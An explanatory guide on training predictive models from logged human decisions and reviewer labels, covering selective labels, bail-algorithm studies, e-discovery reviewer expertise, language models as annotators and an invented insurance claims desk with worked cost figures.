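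The rate among cases with known outcomes can differ greatly from the true rate when staff know something that the log omits. For example, 200 claims may look identical on file, but 40 of the claimants are evasive on the telephone. Handlers refer those 40, and investigators confirm 30. Of the 160 claims that the handlers settle, 8 also needed investigating. The true rate for this kind of claim is therefore 38 in 200, or 19%, but the rate among the referred claims, the only ones with known outcomes, is 75%. A model trained on those outcomes, using only the file, would classify every such claimant as a probable fraudster. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information makes both the predictions and the tests of them misleading.

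Statisticians can correct for the missing outcomes under two assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states formally. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, the decision is unrelated to the outcome. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of receiving the decision that reveals its outcome. The evasive claimants break the first assumption. The second fails whenever staff always decide a certain kind of case the same way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of offenders who are ineligible for bail, so no number of court records would show how they behave on release. Many methods can fill in the missing labels, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) they all rest on assumptions that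 nobody can verify.

Even an observed outcome may result partly from the decision itself. When a hotline worker sends a social worker to a home, the visit may make the child safer, so a later record of "no harm" doesn't mean the visit was unnecessary.

### Predicting the decision or the outcome

An organisation with such a log can train a model on every row to predict what its staff would decide, or on only the rows with a finding to predict what investigators would find. The table divides the invented month's claims into four kinds. As before, all the wrong referrals are honest claims with handwritten receipts. The missed claims now all have expertly forged paperwork.

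| Kind of claim | Claims | Referred | Confirmed | Actually needed investigating | "Refer" rate learned from decisions | Rate learned from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten receipt | 500 | 450 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Several recent claims | 850 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 94% | 100% |
| Very polished paperwork | 300 | 0 | – | 200 | 0% | no data |
| Everything else | 8,350 | 0 | – | 0 | 0% | no data |

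The model trained on decisions reproduces the handlers' distrust of handwritten receipts, which is a systematic error. The model trained on outcomes gets those claims right but slightly overestimates the risk from repeat claimants, because handlers settled the 50 honest ones. It has nothing to learn from for claims with polished paperwork, so its predictions there will depend on whatever those claims happen to share with the others. Neither model would find the 200 forgeries.

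The outcome can also be the wrong target. Allegheny County's model predicts whether an investigation will end with the child's removal from home. Hotline workers need to know whether the child is at risk, which is a broader question, because many children at risk need help that keeps the family together. De-Arteaga and colleagues call the difference between the recorded outcome and the real aim the "construct gap". They cite an American health programme that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with similar needs, so a model that predicted cost accurately could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

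### What the bail studies found

Judges in many American courts receive cases more or less at random, and some release far more defendants than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences in a method they call contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom fail to appear, and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, with 14 failures. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have the algorithm jail the 10 it rates riskiest. If fewer than 14 of the remaining 80 failed to appear, the algorithm has chosen better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The comparison doesn't require guessing how anyone the judges jailed would have behaved, and it works even if the judges had information that the algorithm lacked. But the result applies to an algorithm that chooses among defendants the lenient judge has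 already decided to release, since it never had to assess the 10 he jailed. The researchers tested the method on health care and insurance data as well as criminal justice data.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to about 758,000 New York City cases. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict failure to appear, the risk that state law told judges to consider. In their simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. Unlike contraction, the simulation needed estimated outcomes for jailed defendants, which the researchers based on the outcomes of released defendants with similar records.

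A judge may depart from the algorithm's ranking without having misjudged the risk. In a report on New York's judges, UChicago Crime Lab (2024) counts only a wrong estimate of risk for some group of defendants as a systematic prediction mistake, not a judge's own view of which cases deserve bail. A judge might be more lenient towards younger defendants, or those with unusual family circumstances. The researchers observe neither those preferences nor everything the judge learned in court. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some other aims judges might have and found that their algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities. That makes it harder to explain the whole gap between the judges and the algorithm by judges' other goals, but they couldn't check aims that no one recorded.

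Algorithms did less well in a randomised trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared 943 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge had no algorithmic advice with 948 in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment. This tool scores defendants' risk from their age and nine factors about their criminal history, and a separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the recommendations automatically would have done worse than the judge. The recommendations were also harsher. In the hearings without advice, the judge imposed cash bail in 25% of cases, while the formula would have recommended it in 36%. A large language model acting alone also did worse than the judge.

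An invented example from the claims desk shows how the researchers could compare the errors made with and without a model's advice, even though nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done without it. The desk splits a month's claims at random into two halves of 5,000 and gives the model's advice to the handlers of one half. Unadvised handlers refer 600 claims, of which investigators confirm 400. Advised handlers refer 650, of which investigators confirm 430. Both halves should contain about the same number of claims that need investigating, so the advised handlers missed about 30 fewer, but they also made 20 more wrong referrals. The desk can calculate both differences without knowing how many claims either group missed.

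Judging a model that would act alone is harder. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lending company whose data showed what happened when an officer approved a loan the model would have refused, but not when an officer refused one the model would have approved. If the desk's model would refer 300 claims that handlers settled, those 300 alone could put its error rate anywhere from 3 percentage points below the handlers' to 3 points above. Dane County's data were more informative because the outcome was on record for most disagreements. In the unadvised hearings, the judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and their behaviour was recorded. In only 89 cases did the judge require cash bail when the tool recommended release.

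The two findings are compatible, since Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a model trained on New York's records, while Dane County used a fixed formula with few inputs. But the Dane County trial tested real decisions, and its result is closer to what other research has found. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on judicial decisions and concluded that AI aids have so far had modest effects at most. A simulation on old data is therefore not enough reason for an organisation to assume that a model trained on recorded outcomes will outperform its staff.

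### Using agreement among staff in place of outcomes

When experts nearly always make the same decision, that consistency is often why the outcome is missing. For example, doctors who can confidently rule out a disease don't order the test, so there is no test result. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating such agreement as evidence and using the decision as the label.

Most logs contain one person's decision per case, so the method has to infer agreement. It first trains a model to predict staff decisions from the recorded features, and selects cases where the model gives one decision a probability of at least, say, 95%. It then estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's past cases counted slightly more. If the prediction depends on one or two people, the method rejects the decision as a label, since it may reflect a habit rather than a consensus. The decision becomes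 the label for cases that pass both checks, and the other cases are labelled with the observed outcome where there is one. A high threshold also gives some protection against the influence of information that staff had but did not record. If what handlers heard on the telephone often changed their minds, the model could not predict their decisions so confidently from the file.

The researchers tested this on emergency department records with 20 simulated triage workers. Patients needed priority if they were likely to be admitted to hospital, were over 65 or were in severe pain, but the only recorded outcome was admission. The researchers measured each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A model trained on admissions scored 0.796, and models trained on the workers' decisions scored between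 0.43 and 0.55. Combining the two labels gave about 0.86, even when the workers were usually wrong about one group of patients. The set-up was favourable, though, because the workers were almost always right about everybody else.

The method's main weakness is bias that the workers share. In tests, the combined model scored 0.816 when half of the workers turned away every woman, and 0.807 when all of them turned away 80% of the women who needed priority. When all of them turned away every woman, the score fell to 0.602, far below the outcome model's 0.795. Comparing how often a model selects men and women gave some warning. Adding the workers' decisions shifted the gap in selection rates by 0.59 in the worst case and by 0.10 to 0.21 in the others. However, a shift can also be a correction, and analysing the log alone can't establish whether a belief the workers share is correct.

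On the real hotline data, the method found cases that workers treated as high risk but that a model trained on removals from home missed. It was also significantly more precise on those cases. These results support using staff decisions as training labels for such cases, provided the workers were right about them.

On the claims desk, the method would correct one of the handlers' mistakes and reinforce another. Handlers refer 90% of claims with handwritten receipts. That is below the 95% threshold, so those claims would keep the investigators' findings as labels, and the model would learn that they are honest. If handlers referred 96%, the model would learn their prejudice instead. Handlers settle every claim with polished paperwork, which meets the threshold, so the method would label all 200 forgeries "settle".

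Disagreement between decision-makers can be informative too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses it, as contraction does. If claims reach handlers more or less at random, a suspicious handler's referrals reveal outcomes for the sort of claim that a trusting colleague would have paid. This doesn't help with claims that every handler settles.

### Whether a model can surpass the people it learned from

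A model trained to imitate people can outperform all of them if their mistakes are of the right kind. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The models had no access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and those trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 in games against the chess program Stockfish.

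They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as its training suggests players would, including blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat the best of its experts, under the idealised assumption that each expert is equally likely to label any case, because its performance is the average of theirs. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, presumably those where individual players blunder in different ways.

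A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that these players' moves were too similar for a vote to remove many errors, and moves in the common positions they measured did vary less than in the lower-rated games. With three datasets, this explanation is plausible but not established. They also point out that removing errors from human play does not show that a model can find solutions beyond human ability.

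The same effect could help or harm the claims desk. If handlers decide 80% of a certain kind of claim correctly and make random mistakes on the rest, a model that always gives their most common answer will be right every time. But for handwritten receipts their most common answer is "refer", so the model would refer them all.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished several ways a model can surpass its sources. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent and scattered over many wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common. If the only options were to refer or settle, the errors of such experts would all fall on the same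 wrong answer, making it the most common.

When experts share misconceptions, a model trained on their work can still surpass them if each expert writes mostly about what they know. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that this requires each to supply more of the examples on which they are the better judge. A claims desk's log fits this pattern if motor claims go to motor specialists, but not if difficult claims go to whoever is free. The model can also combine facts when no single expert knew all of them, although the experiment that showed this left out false facts for simplicity.

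Chess players have ratings, so Zhang and colleagues could measure whether the model had become better than the players. An organisation that measures a model by its agreement with past decisions would count the model as wrong whenever it made a better decision than staff had.

### Accepting, relabelling or discarding logged decisions

No single rule suits a whole log, so the insurer has to sort it into parts.

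1. Split the log at every change of policy, form or computer system. Discard decisions that staff could not freely make, such as settlements in weeks when the investigation unit was full.

2. Write down what the model is supposed to achieve, and compare that with the recorded outcome. If the outcome covers only part of the aim, as removal from home does for a child at risk, have qualified reviewers relabel a sample against the full aim before relying on it.

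3. Where a trustworthy outcome exists, use it instead of the decision. The 450 honest claims with handwritten receipts become "settle", whatever the handlers did.

4. Investigate a random sample of the cases whose outcomes are missing. If the desk investigates 500 of its 8,750 settled claims, it should find about 11 that needed it. Allowing for chance, that would suggest between roughly 85 and 315 missed claims a month. In training, each audited claim should count 17.5 times, because it stands for that many settled ones.

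5. Accept a decision as a label only where several people nearly always decide alike, the file contains what they relied on and an audit supports them. An audit of 300 such cases that finds no errors gives about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

6. Send the remaining cases to reviewers if the file holds enough to judge them. Discard those that turned on something no one wrote down, such as a claimant's manner on the telephone.

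The 500 investigations in step 4 would add 40% to the unit's monthly work, and nearly all of them would trouble honest customers. In some services the step is also unacceptable. No court, for example, would release dangerous defendants at random to complete a dataset. An organisation that cannot take this step has to rely instead on differences between its decision-makers, or on reviewers, and accept a wider range of uncertainty.

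The insurer should record the origin of every label it keeps, whether an investigator's finding, a handler's decision or a later review. The STANDING Together recommendations for health data, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, include describing how labels were produced and warning wherever they depended on individual discretion. If an audit later finds a fault in one handler's decisions, the insurer can use this record to remove them from the training data.

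## Which review tasks need a specialist

People have to supply the labels that an organisation can't recover from its records, and the best-qualified people cost the most. A specialist is worth the extra money only if experience has made them better at the particular judgement under review. Experience improves such judgement in some jobs but mostly doesn't in others.

### When experience produces skill

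In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote an article about when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions very fast. They agreed that the work must contain regular patterns that reliably link what a person can observe now to what happens next, and that the person must have had a chance to learn those patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Where either condition fails, experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate. They added that a professional may be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others.

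James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992, after reviewing research on experts in many occupations. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters performed well, while clinical psychologists, court judges and parole officers performed badly. Nurses and physicians appeared in both groups. Shanteau attributed the difference largely to the tasks. Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than human behaviour, met similar problems repeatedly and found out whether they had been right.

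Judges get no feedback on the defendants they jail, so making bail decisions does little to improve their judgment. The same missing outcomes make bail records poor training data.

### Three tasks compared

An air traffic controller who clears an aircraft to climb can watch over the next few minutes whether it stays clear of others. Aircraft also move in regular patterns, because they follow known physics and published procedures. Experienced controllers should therefore be good at judging whether a clearance proposed by a model is safe, and it would be hard to justify using anyone else. They get weaker feedback on whether a different clearance would have saved fuel, because they can't observe the results of clearances they didn't give.

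On the hypothetical claims desk, the quality of feedback depends on the kind of claim. Investigators clear every claim they receive that has a handwritten receipt, so handlers could learn to stop distrusting these receipts if somebody sent them the findings. Handlers settle every claim with expertly forged paperwork, so nobody investigates those claims, and a handler with twenty years' experience has had no more chance to learn from the forgeries than one with two. Senior investigators know more about fraud in general, but their experience also comes from claims that somebody found suspicious enough to refer.

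Legal document review offers even less feedback. When a junior lawyer marks an email as relevant to a lawsuit, they usually learn whether that was right only if the lawyer in charge corrects the label. The patterns a reviewer has to learn also depend partly on what that lawyer has decided "relevant" means in this case. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that general experience of reviewing documents should matter less than knowing what the lawyer in charge wants.

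Some decisions in the same lawsuit need legal training. Lawyers may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential advice to their client, but identifying these takes legal expertise as well as knowledge of the subject (Oard and Webber, 2013, *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*). Disclosing one by mistake is also hard to undo, because a court may order the other side to return it, but their lawyers will already have read it.

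### Who should train a document classifier

Since the early 2010s, lawyers and computer scientists have argued over who should train the software that sorts documents for lawsuits. Someone labels a sample of documents as relevant or not relevant, and the software learns from those labels to rank the rest. The traditional view was that a subject-matter expert should do the labelling, usually the senior lawyer who knew the case best.

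Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, measured how a text classifier performs when someone other than the authoritative assessor labels its training documents. They used an existing collection of news articles that several people had labelled for the same topics, with one person's labels counting as authoritative. They trained classifiers on the other people's labels and tested them against the authoritative ones. On average, a reader had to go 25% deeper into these classifiers' rankings to find as many relevant documents as with a classifier trained on the authoritative labels. The classifiers' yes-or-no decisions suffered more than their rankings did. One likely reason is that another labeller can be consistently stricter than the authoritative assessor, which puts the cutoff in the wrong place but leaves the order of documents mostly intact.

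Webber pointed out in a comment on a legal blog that cheaper trainers might still save money overall. Suppose a senior lawyer costs $400 an hour, a contract lawyer costs $60, and both review 50 documents an hour. These rates are invented, although Oard and Webber cite 50 to 60 documents an hour as an industry average. Labelling 2,000 training documents would cost $16,000 with the senior lawyer and $2,400 with the contract lawyer, a saving of $13,600. If reviewers would have to read the top 20,000 documents in the ranking trained on the senior lawyer's labels, suppose they would have to read another 5,000 in the contract lawyer's. That would cost $6,000 at the lower rate, leaving the client $7,600 ahead. At the same ratio, the senior lawyer would be the cheaper choice if reviewers had to read more than about 45,000 documents in the senior lawyer's ranking.

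Roegiest, Cormack and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Surrogate Assessments on High-Recall Retrieval*, re-analysed data from earlier studies and found that the harm could be larger. When classifiers were trained once on a fixed batch of labels, replacing the authority with a single surrogate often meant reading much further down the ranking to find the same share of relevant documents. It helped to use several surrogates, whose different ideas of relevance covered more of what the authority wanted, and to have a surrogate label borderline documents as relevant. With these changes, rankings trained by surrogates could match those trained by the authority, and sometimes beat them.

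### What happens when the surrogate becomes the authority

Roegiest and colleagues then swapped the roles, treating the surrogate's labels as correct and using the original authority's labels for training. The results still held, so the original authority was now the worse trainer.

Classifiers scored lower when trained on one person's labels and tested on the other's, in both directions, which suggests that the authority and the surrogate had different ideas of what was relevant, and not simply that the authority was more skilled. Suppose the surrogate shared the authority's view of relevance but got a fifth of the labels wrong at random. Given enough data, a classifier trained on either person's labels would learn roughly the same thing. Both classifiers would then match about 80% of the surrogate's labels, so training on the authority's labels would not lower the score. Roegiest's (2017)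 doctoral thesis, *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery*, attributes the surrogates' apparent inferiority to differences of opinion rather than to less ability to identify relevance.

The swap can't rule out a lack of skill. A surrogate who makes the same mistake every time will also produce a penalty in both directions, because a classifier trained on correct labels will disagree with her about those documents. In a lawsuit, it makes little practical difference whether she is making a mistake or a different judgment, since the authority's view defines the right answer and she has to be corrected either way. The difference does matter on the claims desk. An investigator may want to refer anyone who exaggerates the value of a stolen bicycle, while a handler thinks only invented losses are worth the unit's time. The insurer can settle that by choosing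 a policy. But if the handler believes that handwritten receipts indicate fraud, investigations can show that she is wrong.

### Law students and library students

*Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users’ Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* (Wang, 2011) compared people with and without legal training. Four law students and four library science students each judged 400 documents from TREC's mock lawsuits, 100 for each of four requests. Half of the documents for each request were relevant according to TREC's final labels. All eight students had the guidelines that TREC gave its own assessors but could not ask a lawyer about difficult documents.

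| | Law students | Library students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents judged correctly | 65% | 65% |
| Other documents judged correctly | 88% | 82% |
| All documents judged correctly | 77% | 73% |
| Documents judged per hour | 30.5 | 26.8 |

Wang concluded that people without much legal knowledge could probably do this work, especially with good guidelines and an authority to consult. Results varied much more between individuals than between the groups. One law student found only 26% of the relevant documents for one request, and another found 88% for a different request.

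The six-point gap on irrelevant documents would matter more in a real case, where relevant documents are rare. If 500 out of 10,000 documents were relevant and these rates held, reviewers from either group would find 325 of them. The law students would also mark 1,140 irrelevant documents as relevant, and the library students 1,710. The real error counts should be lower, because Wang deliberately included many documents that had been the subject of successful appeals, which all the reviewers found harder. The gap is also uncertain because each group had four people.

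The guidelines seem to have affected the results more than the students' training did. One request concerned a technical accounting standard, but all the students found it the easiest because its guidelines listed key terms to look for. They could judge many of its documents correctly without feeling that they understood them. The students performed worst on a request about whether the company would meet its financial forecasts, which was harder to reduce to a list. When an authority can write down most of what matters, it needs specialist reviewers less.

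The law students were still in training, so we can't tell from Wang's study how either group would compare with a lawyer who had run many such cases. Its findings also conflict with another small study Wang reports, in which Efthimiadis and Hotchkiss concluded that legal training was critical for assessing relevance in a legal proceeding, though not for writing search queries.

### Few experts or many reviewers

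The lawyer Ralph Losey, the most prominent defender of expert trainers, argued in his blog series *Less Is More* (2013) that one expert, or very few, should train the software because every additional person adds inconsistency. His evidence, reported in e-Discovery Team's *A Modest Contribution to the Science of Search* (2013), came from reviewing the same 699,082 Enron documents twice by himself, taking about 52 hours each time. He found his two sets of decisions relatively consistent and credited this to expertise, good software and quality control.

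One person reviewing one collection can't establish that, particularly when he is testing his own theory. OrcaTec, a company that made document review software, also pointed out that Losey had admitted narrowing his idea of relevance between the two reviews. If an expert's standard changes, his own labels can't show which of his reviews was better.

Jeremy Pickens, who had just published the study with Webber, raised a different problem in the comments under Losey's post. Losey hoped to prove his theory with data from a real lawsuit involving Oracle. But contract lawyers had taken part in the review that supplied the "correct" answers, and Losey considered such lawyers too unreliable to train software. Pickens asked how their labels could then show which training method was best. Losey replied that using contract lawyers in a review did not mean they made the final decisions. In his own cases,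 he said, they checked documents after an expert had trained the software, and he or a delegate rechecked any document they changed from relevant to irrelevant. Pickens doubted that an expert could recheck every decision without making the contract lawyers' work pointless.

They were partly discussing different errors. Adding trainers makes the labels less consistent, as the blog eDiscovery Science (2016) noted, but a team following one director's instructions is about as likely as a single reviewer to be systematically wrong. Losey's rule therefore makes the labels more consistent but does little about an expert's blind spots. John Tredennick, who also challenged the rule that only experts should train these systems, attributed it to a common-sense belief that a good ranking needs consistent, correct labels.

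A single expert is much more consistent than a group, but may still change their mind about a fair number of documents. Consistency is commonly measured by overlap, the number of documents marked relevant in both of two reviews divided by the number marked relevant in at least one. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects figures from earlier studies, in which overlap between different professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. When a state archivist judged the same records at two different times, the overlap between his two reviews was between 0.602 and 0.806.

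Both arrangements are still in use, and the law firm WilmerHale's *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology Assisted Review* (2026) describes them. In one, experts train a model on a sample and then apply it to the remaining documents. In the other, the software keeps learning while ordinary reviewers work through the documents it ranks highest, which takes less of an expert's time. Baksa's *The 2019 EDRM TAR Guidelines* (2019) reported that industry guidelines had already acknowledged this saving but kept a role for the expert in training the model and checking reviewers' accuracy.

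### Non-experts in search and medicine

Research on search engines separates two kinds of knowledge that people often group together as "expertise". *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three grades of judge. Gold judges were experts in the type of search task and had written the search topics, silver judges were experts who had not written the topics, and bronze judges were neither experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the grades was low. Bailey and colleagues concluded that a set of test searches was not completely robust to switching between judges with widely different expertise, so replacing gold judges with bronze ones could affect how search engines compared.

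A silver judge is like an experienced lawyer who joins a case late. She knows how to review documents, but she did not decide what this request means and can't learn that from her general experience.

Duhaime and colleagues reported in 2023 that groups of screened non-experts diagnosed images of skin lesions more accurately than individual clinicians did. Everything the groups had to judge was in the picture, and an organiser who knows the diagnoses can select people who do well and correct the others immediately. This gives beginners the regular patterns and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought skill required. But the study compared groups with individuals, and a group of clinicians would also have benefited from pooling its answers. The result therefore supports buying several cheap opinions instead of one expensive one. It does not show that a single non-expert can replace a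 dermatologist.

### Whether a language model can replace the specialist

A language model could now also be used in place of the lower-paid reviewer, and possibly the specialist. In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave published a test on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. A document counted as responsive, meaning it had to be given to the other side, only if it bore on compliance with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. A specialist labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing any other answers and found 73 responsive.

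Robert Keeling led a study that compared two document review workflows. One used aiR for Review, in which a language model judges each document from written instructions. In the other, 24 reviewers worked with an older kind of classifier that learned from their labels. According to Keeling, who described the study for the product's maker in *Results Are In*, the language model found 88% of the responsive documents and the team found 64%. Of the documents selected, 29% of the language model's were responsive, compared with 39% of the team's. The first workflow took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, and the second took 1,123 hours.

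The time saving is very large, but Cormack and Grossman showed that the language model's 88% can't be fairly compared with the older classifier's 64%. In the team's workflow, a document the older classifier selected counted only if a junior contract lawyer also approved it. The language model's selections had no such check. If the contract lawyers' decisions are applied to both, the language model finds 59.5% and the older classifier still finds 64%. If they are applied to neither, the figures are 88% and 97.2%, although the older classifier had to select about three quarters of the collection to reach 97.2%. The contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the specialist considered responsive, so any software whose selections needed their approval could find at most 66%.

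Cormack and Grossman also trained a classifier they had designed on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels. The table shows the overlap between the specialist and each alternative.

| Compared with the specialist | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 0.322 |
| Classifier trained on 2,000 of their labels | 0.361 |
| Language model, marginal documents included | 0.275 |
| Language model, clearly responsive documents only | 0.421 |

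The classifier agreed with the specialist slightly more than the lawyers who trained it did. That fits the earlier evidence that a model can remove some of its trainers' random errors, but the sample had only 73 responsive documents, so the difference could easily be chance. The stricter version of the language model agreed with the specialist most. Its overlap of 0.421 is higher than any figure Cormack and Grossman collected for pairs of professional reviewers, though those figures came from other document collections and requests.

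In this case, a language model could do the work of the junior reviewers. The specialist's judgement was still the standard for testing it, and a lawyer had to write and refine its instructions. Pickens has compared such workflows to the older practice of training a model once and then applying it to the whole collection. According to a summary by his employer, Elevate (2026), his view is that people review documents and write prompts that then act as a fixed model. Whoever writes the prompt takes over the trainer's role, and a misunderstanding in the prompt will affect every document.

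Performance also varies a lot between tasks in the same field. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, using the guidelines that human experts had followed to label them. When they answered directly, four of the models scored between 83.5% and 86.5% on a dataset of legal contracts, but only between 43% and 47% on one about the function of passages in court decisions. Asking them to reason step by step before answering lowered their average scores slightly. Letting three models see each other's answers and reasons raised accuracy, although one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answer even when the others were right.

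Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model can do in late 2026. The forty-point difference between two legal tasks is still a reason for an organisation to test a model on the organisation's own task rather than rely on the model's general performance in "law" or "medicine".

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues that relevance depends on the searcher's whole state of mind, which changes as they search. If a senior lawyer's view of a request shifts after she reads a surprising email, a model lacks that information until she provides it. Better models will not remove this limit. A model may predict an authority's decisions very well, but somebody still has to supply the authority's judgement where that judgement defines the answer.

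### When the model is better than its reviewers

Once a model is more accurate than its reviewers, their labels have the same drawback as past decisions: the model's better answers are marked as mistakes when it is scored against them. Something like this happened in the Redgrave study. After the specialist had finished, the researchers showed him the language model's reasons for 151 documents that it had marked responsive and he had not. He changed 10 of them to responsive. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that his original labels had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. A model that selected exactly those 83 would have appeared wrong about 10.

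Keeling regards the second look as a benefit of combining people with AI, since the specialist kept his original answer in most cases. Cameron doubts that the study can support this. The researchers had no other expert to check whether the model's reasons were correct or only convincing, and they did not use the model to question documents that the specialist had marked responsive. A fairer test would question both his responsive and non-responsive answers and have an independent expert settle any he changed. It could also include some well-written arguments for answers known to be wrong. If the specialist accepts those as readily as the sound ones, the extra documents he finds with the model's help are not good evidence that his judgement has improved.

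When the correct answer eventually becomes known, it is safer to test the model against that than against anyone's opinion. The claims desk can send a random sample of the claims on which its model and its handlers disagree for full investigation, without telling the investigators whether the model or the handler recommended referral. If investigators confirm that referral was right for 30 of 50 claims that only the model recommended referring, the handlers have been labelling good recommendations as errors. The sample has to come from the complete process. Cameron describes how the Redgrave team's own quality check put the share of responsive documents the team had found at 100%, when the actual share was 64%. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, it dropped out of the results and went back to the classifier as a training example, so the check never caught the mistake.

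For work with no such outcome, researchers have studied the problem on tasks where experts can still mark the answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which uses a model that knows more about a task than one group of people but less than a second, more expert group. The less expert group tries to get good answers from the model without seeing the experts' answers, which are used at the end to check the results. Bowman and colleagues tried a version of this in 2022 with exam questions and reading comprehension. People who could talk to an unreliable AI assistant did better than either they or the assistant did alone.

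The invented insurer could run the same experiment with 300 claims that its investigators have already settled. Suppose contractors judge 70% correctly on their own and the model judges 80% correctly. If contractors using the model also score 80%, they may just be copying it. A score of 88% would mean they were catching some of its mistakes, which would give the insurer some reason to use the same procedure on claims that no investigator has time to examine. That reason would be weaker if the model also surpassed the investigators, because contractors might not be able to recognise its remaining mistakes.

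### What a specialist's label costs on the claims desk

Suppose a senior investigator on the invented desk costs £60 an hour and can label six claims an hour from the file, so each label costs £10. A contractor's label costs £2. The investigator gets 5% of labels wrong and the contractor 20%, both at random. Multiplying 1,000 by the earlier formula for the effect of random errors, $1/(1-2e)^2$, gives the number of labels needed to learn as much as from 1,000 perfect ones.

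| | Investigator | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a label | £10 | £2 |
| Labels wrong | 5% | 20% |
| Labels needed | 1,235 | 2,778 |
| Total cost | £12,350 | £5,556 |

Contractors cost less than half as much, even though they make four times as many mistakes. They need a written guide, which adds £2,400 if an investigator spends 40 hours writing it. The savings cover this after about 1,000 contractor labels. Excluding the guide, contractors remain cheaper until they get about 30% of claims wrong. These figures assume each contractor labels different claims. The insurer could instead have three contractors vote on each claim, which would raise accuracy from 80% to about 90% if their errors were independent.

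None of this holds for the 300 claims a month with very polished paperwork, of which 200 are forged. If contractors judge all 300 to be honest, buying more of their labels wastes money. Investigators might recognise 140 of the forgeries if they read all 300 files closely, which would take 50 hours and cost £3,000, or about £21 per forgery found.

Having investigators label all 10,000 claims would cost £100,000 a month and occupy about ten of them full time. Giving the 300 claims with polished paperwork to investigators and the other 9,700 to contractors would cost £22,400 a month. The insurer can divide the work this way only if its audit of settled claims has already shown that polished claims are the ones contractors get wrong.

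## Setting entry requirements and testing candidates

The cost comparison for the invented claims desk assumed that contractors get 20% of claims wrong and investigators 5%. A real insurer would have to measure each person's error rate before using their labels with a model. AI developers who have documented how they qualify reviewers mostly follow the same order. They define the decision, set minimum credentials, test candidates' knowledge, have them review real cases, and then admit, retrain or reject them. The checks that take the least staff time come first, so that senior staff assess fewer people.

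### Writing down the decision and its hard cases

The insurer should start by stating in one sentence what a reviewer decides and on what information. For the desk, that sentence might be "Using only the claim file, decide whether the investigation unit should examine this claim." A handler who normally telephones claimants can tell from "only the claim file" that she will have to judge without calling them. The insurer should also settle its policy questions now, such as whether an exaggerated price for a stolen bicycle deserves an investigation.

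The next step is to list hard cases, and this list later becomes the plan for the test. The desk already knows of two kinds, honest claims with handwritten receipts and forged claims with very polished paperwork. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) describe POLLUX, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for Russian-language models. They trained its reviewers on texts that were obviously good or bad and on texts that were hard to score. For each hard text, they also wrote a short guide to reasoning about it.

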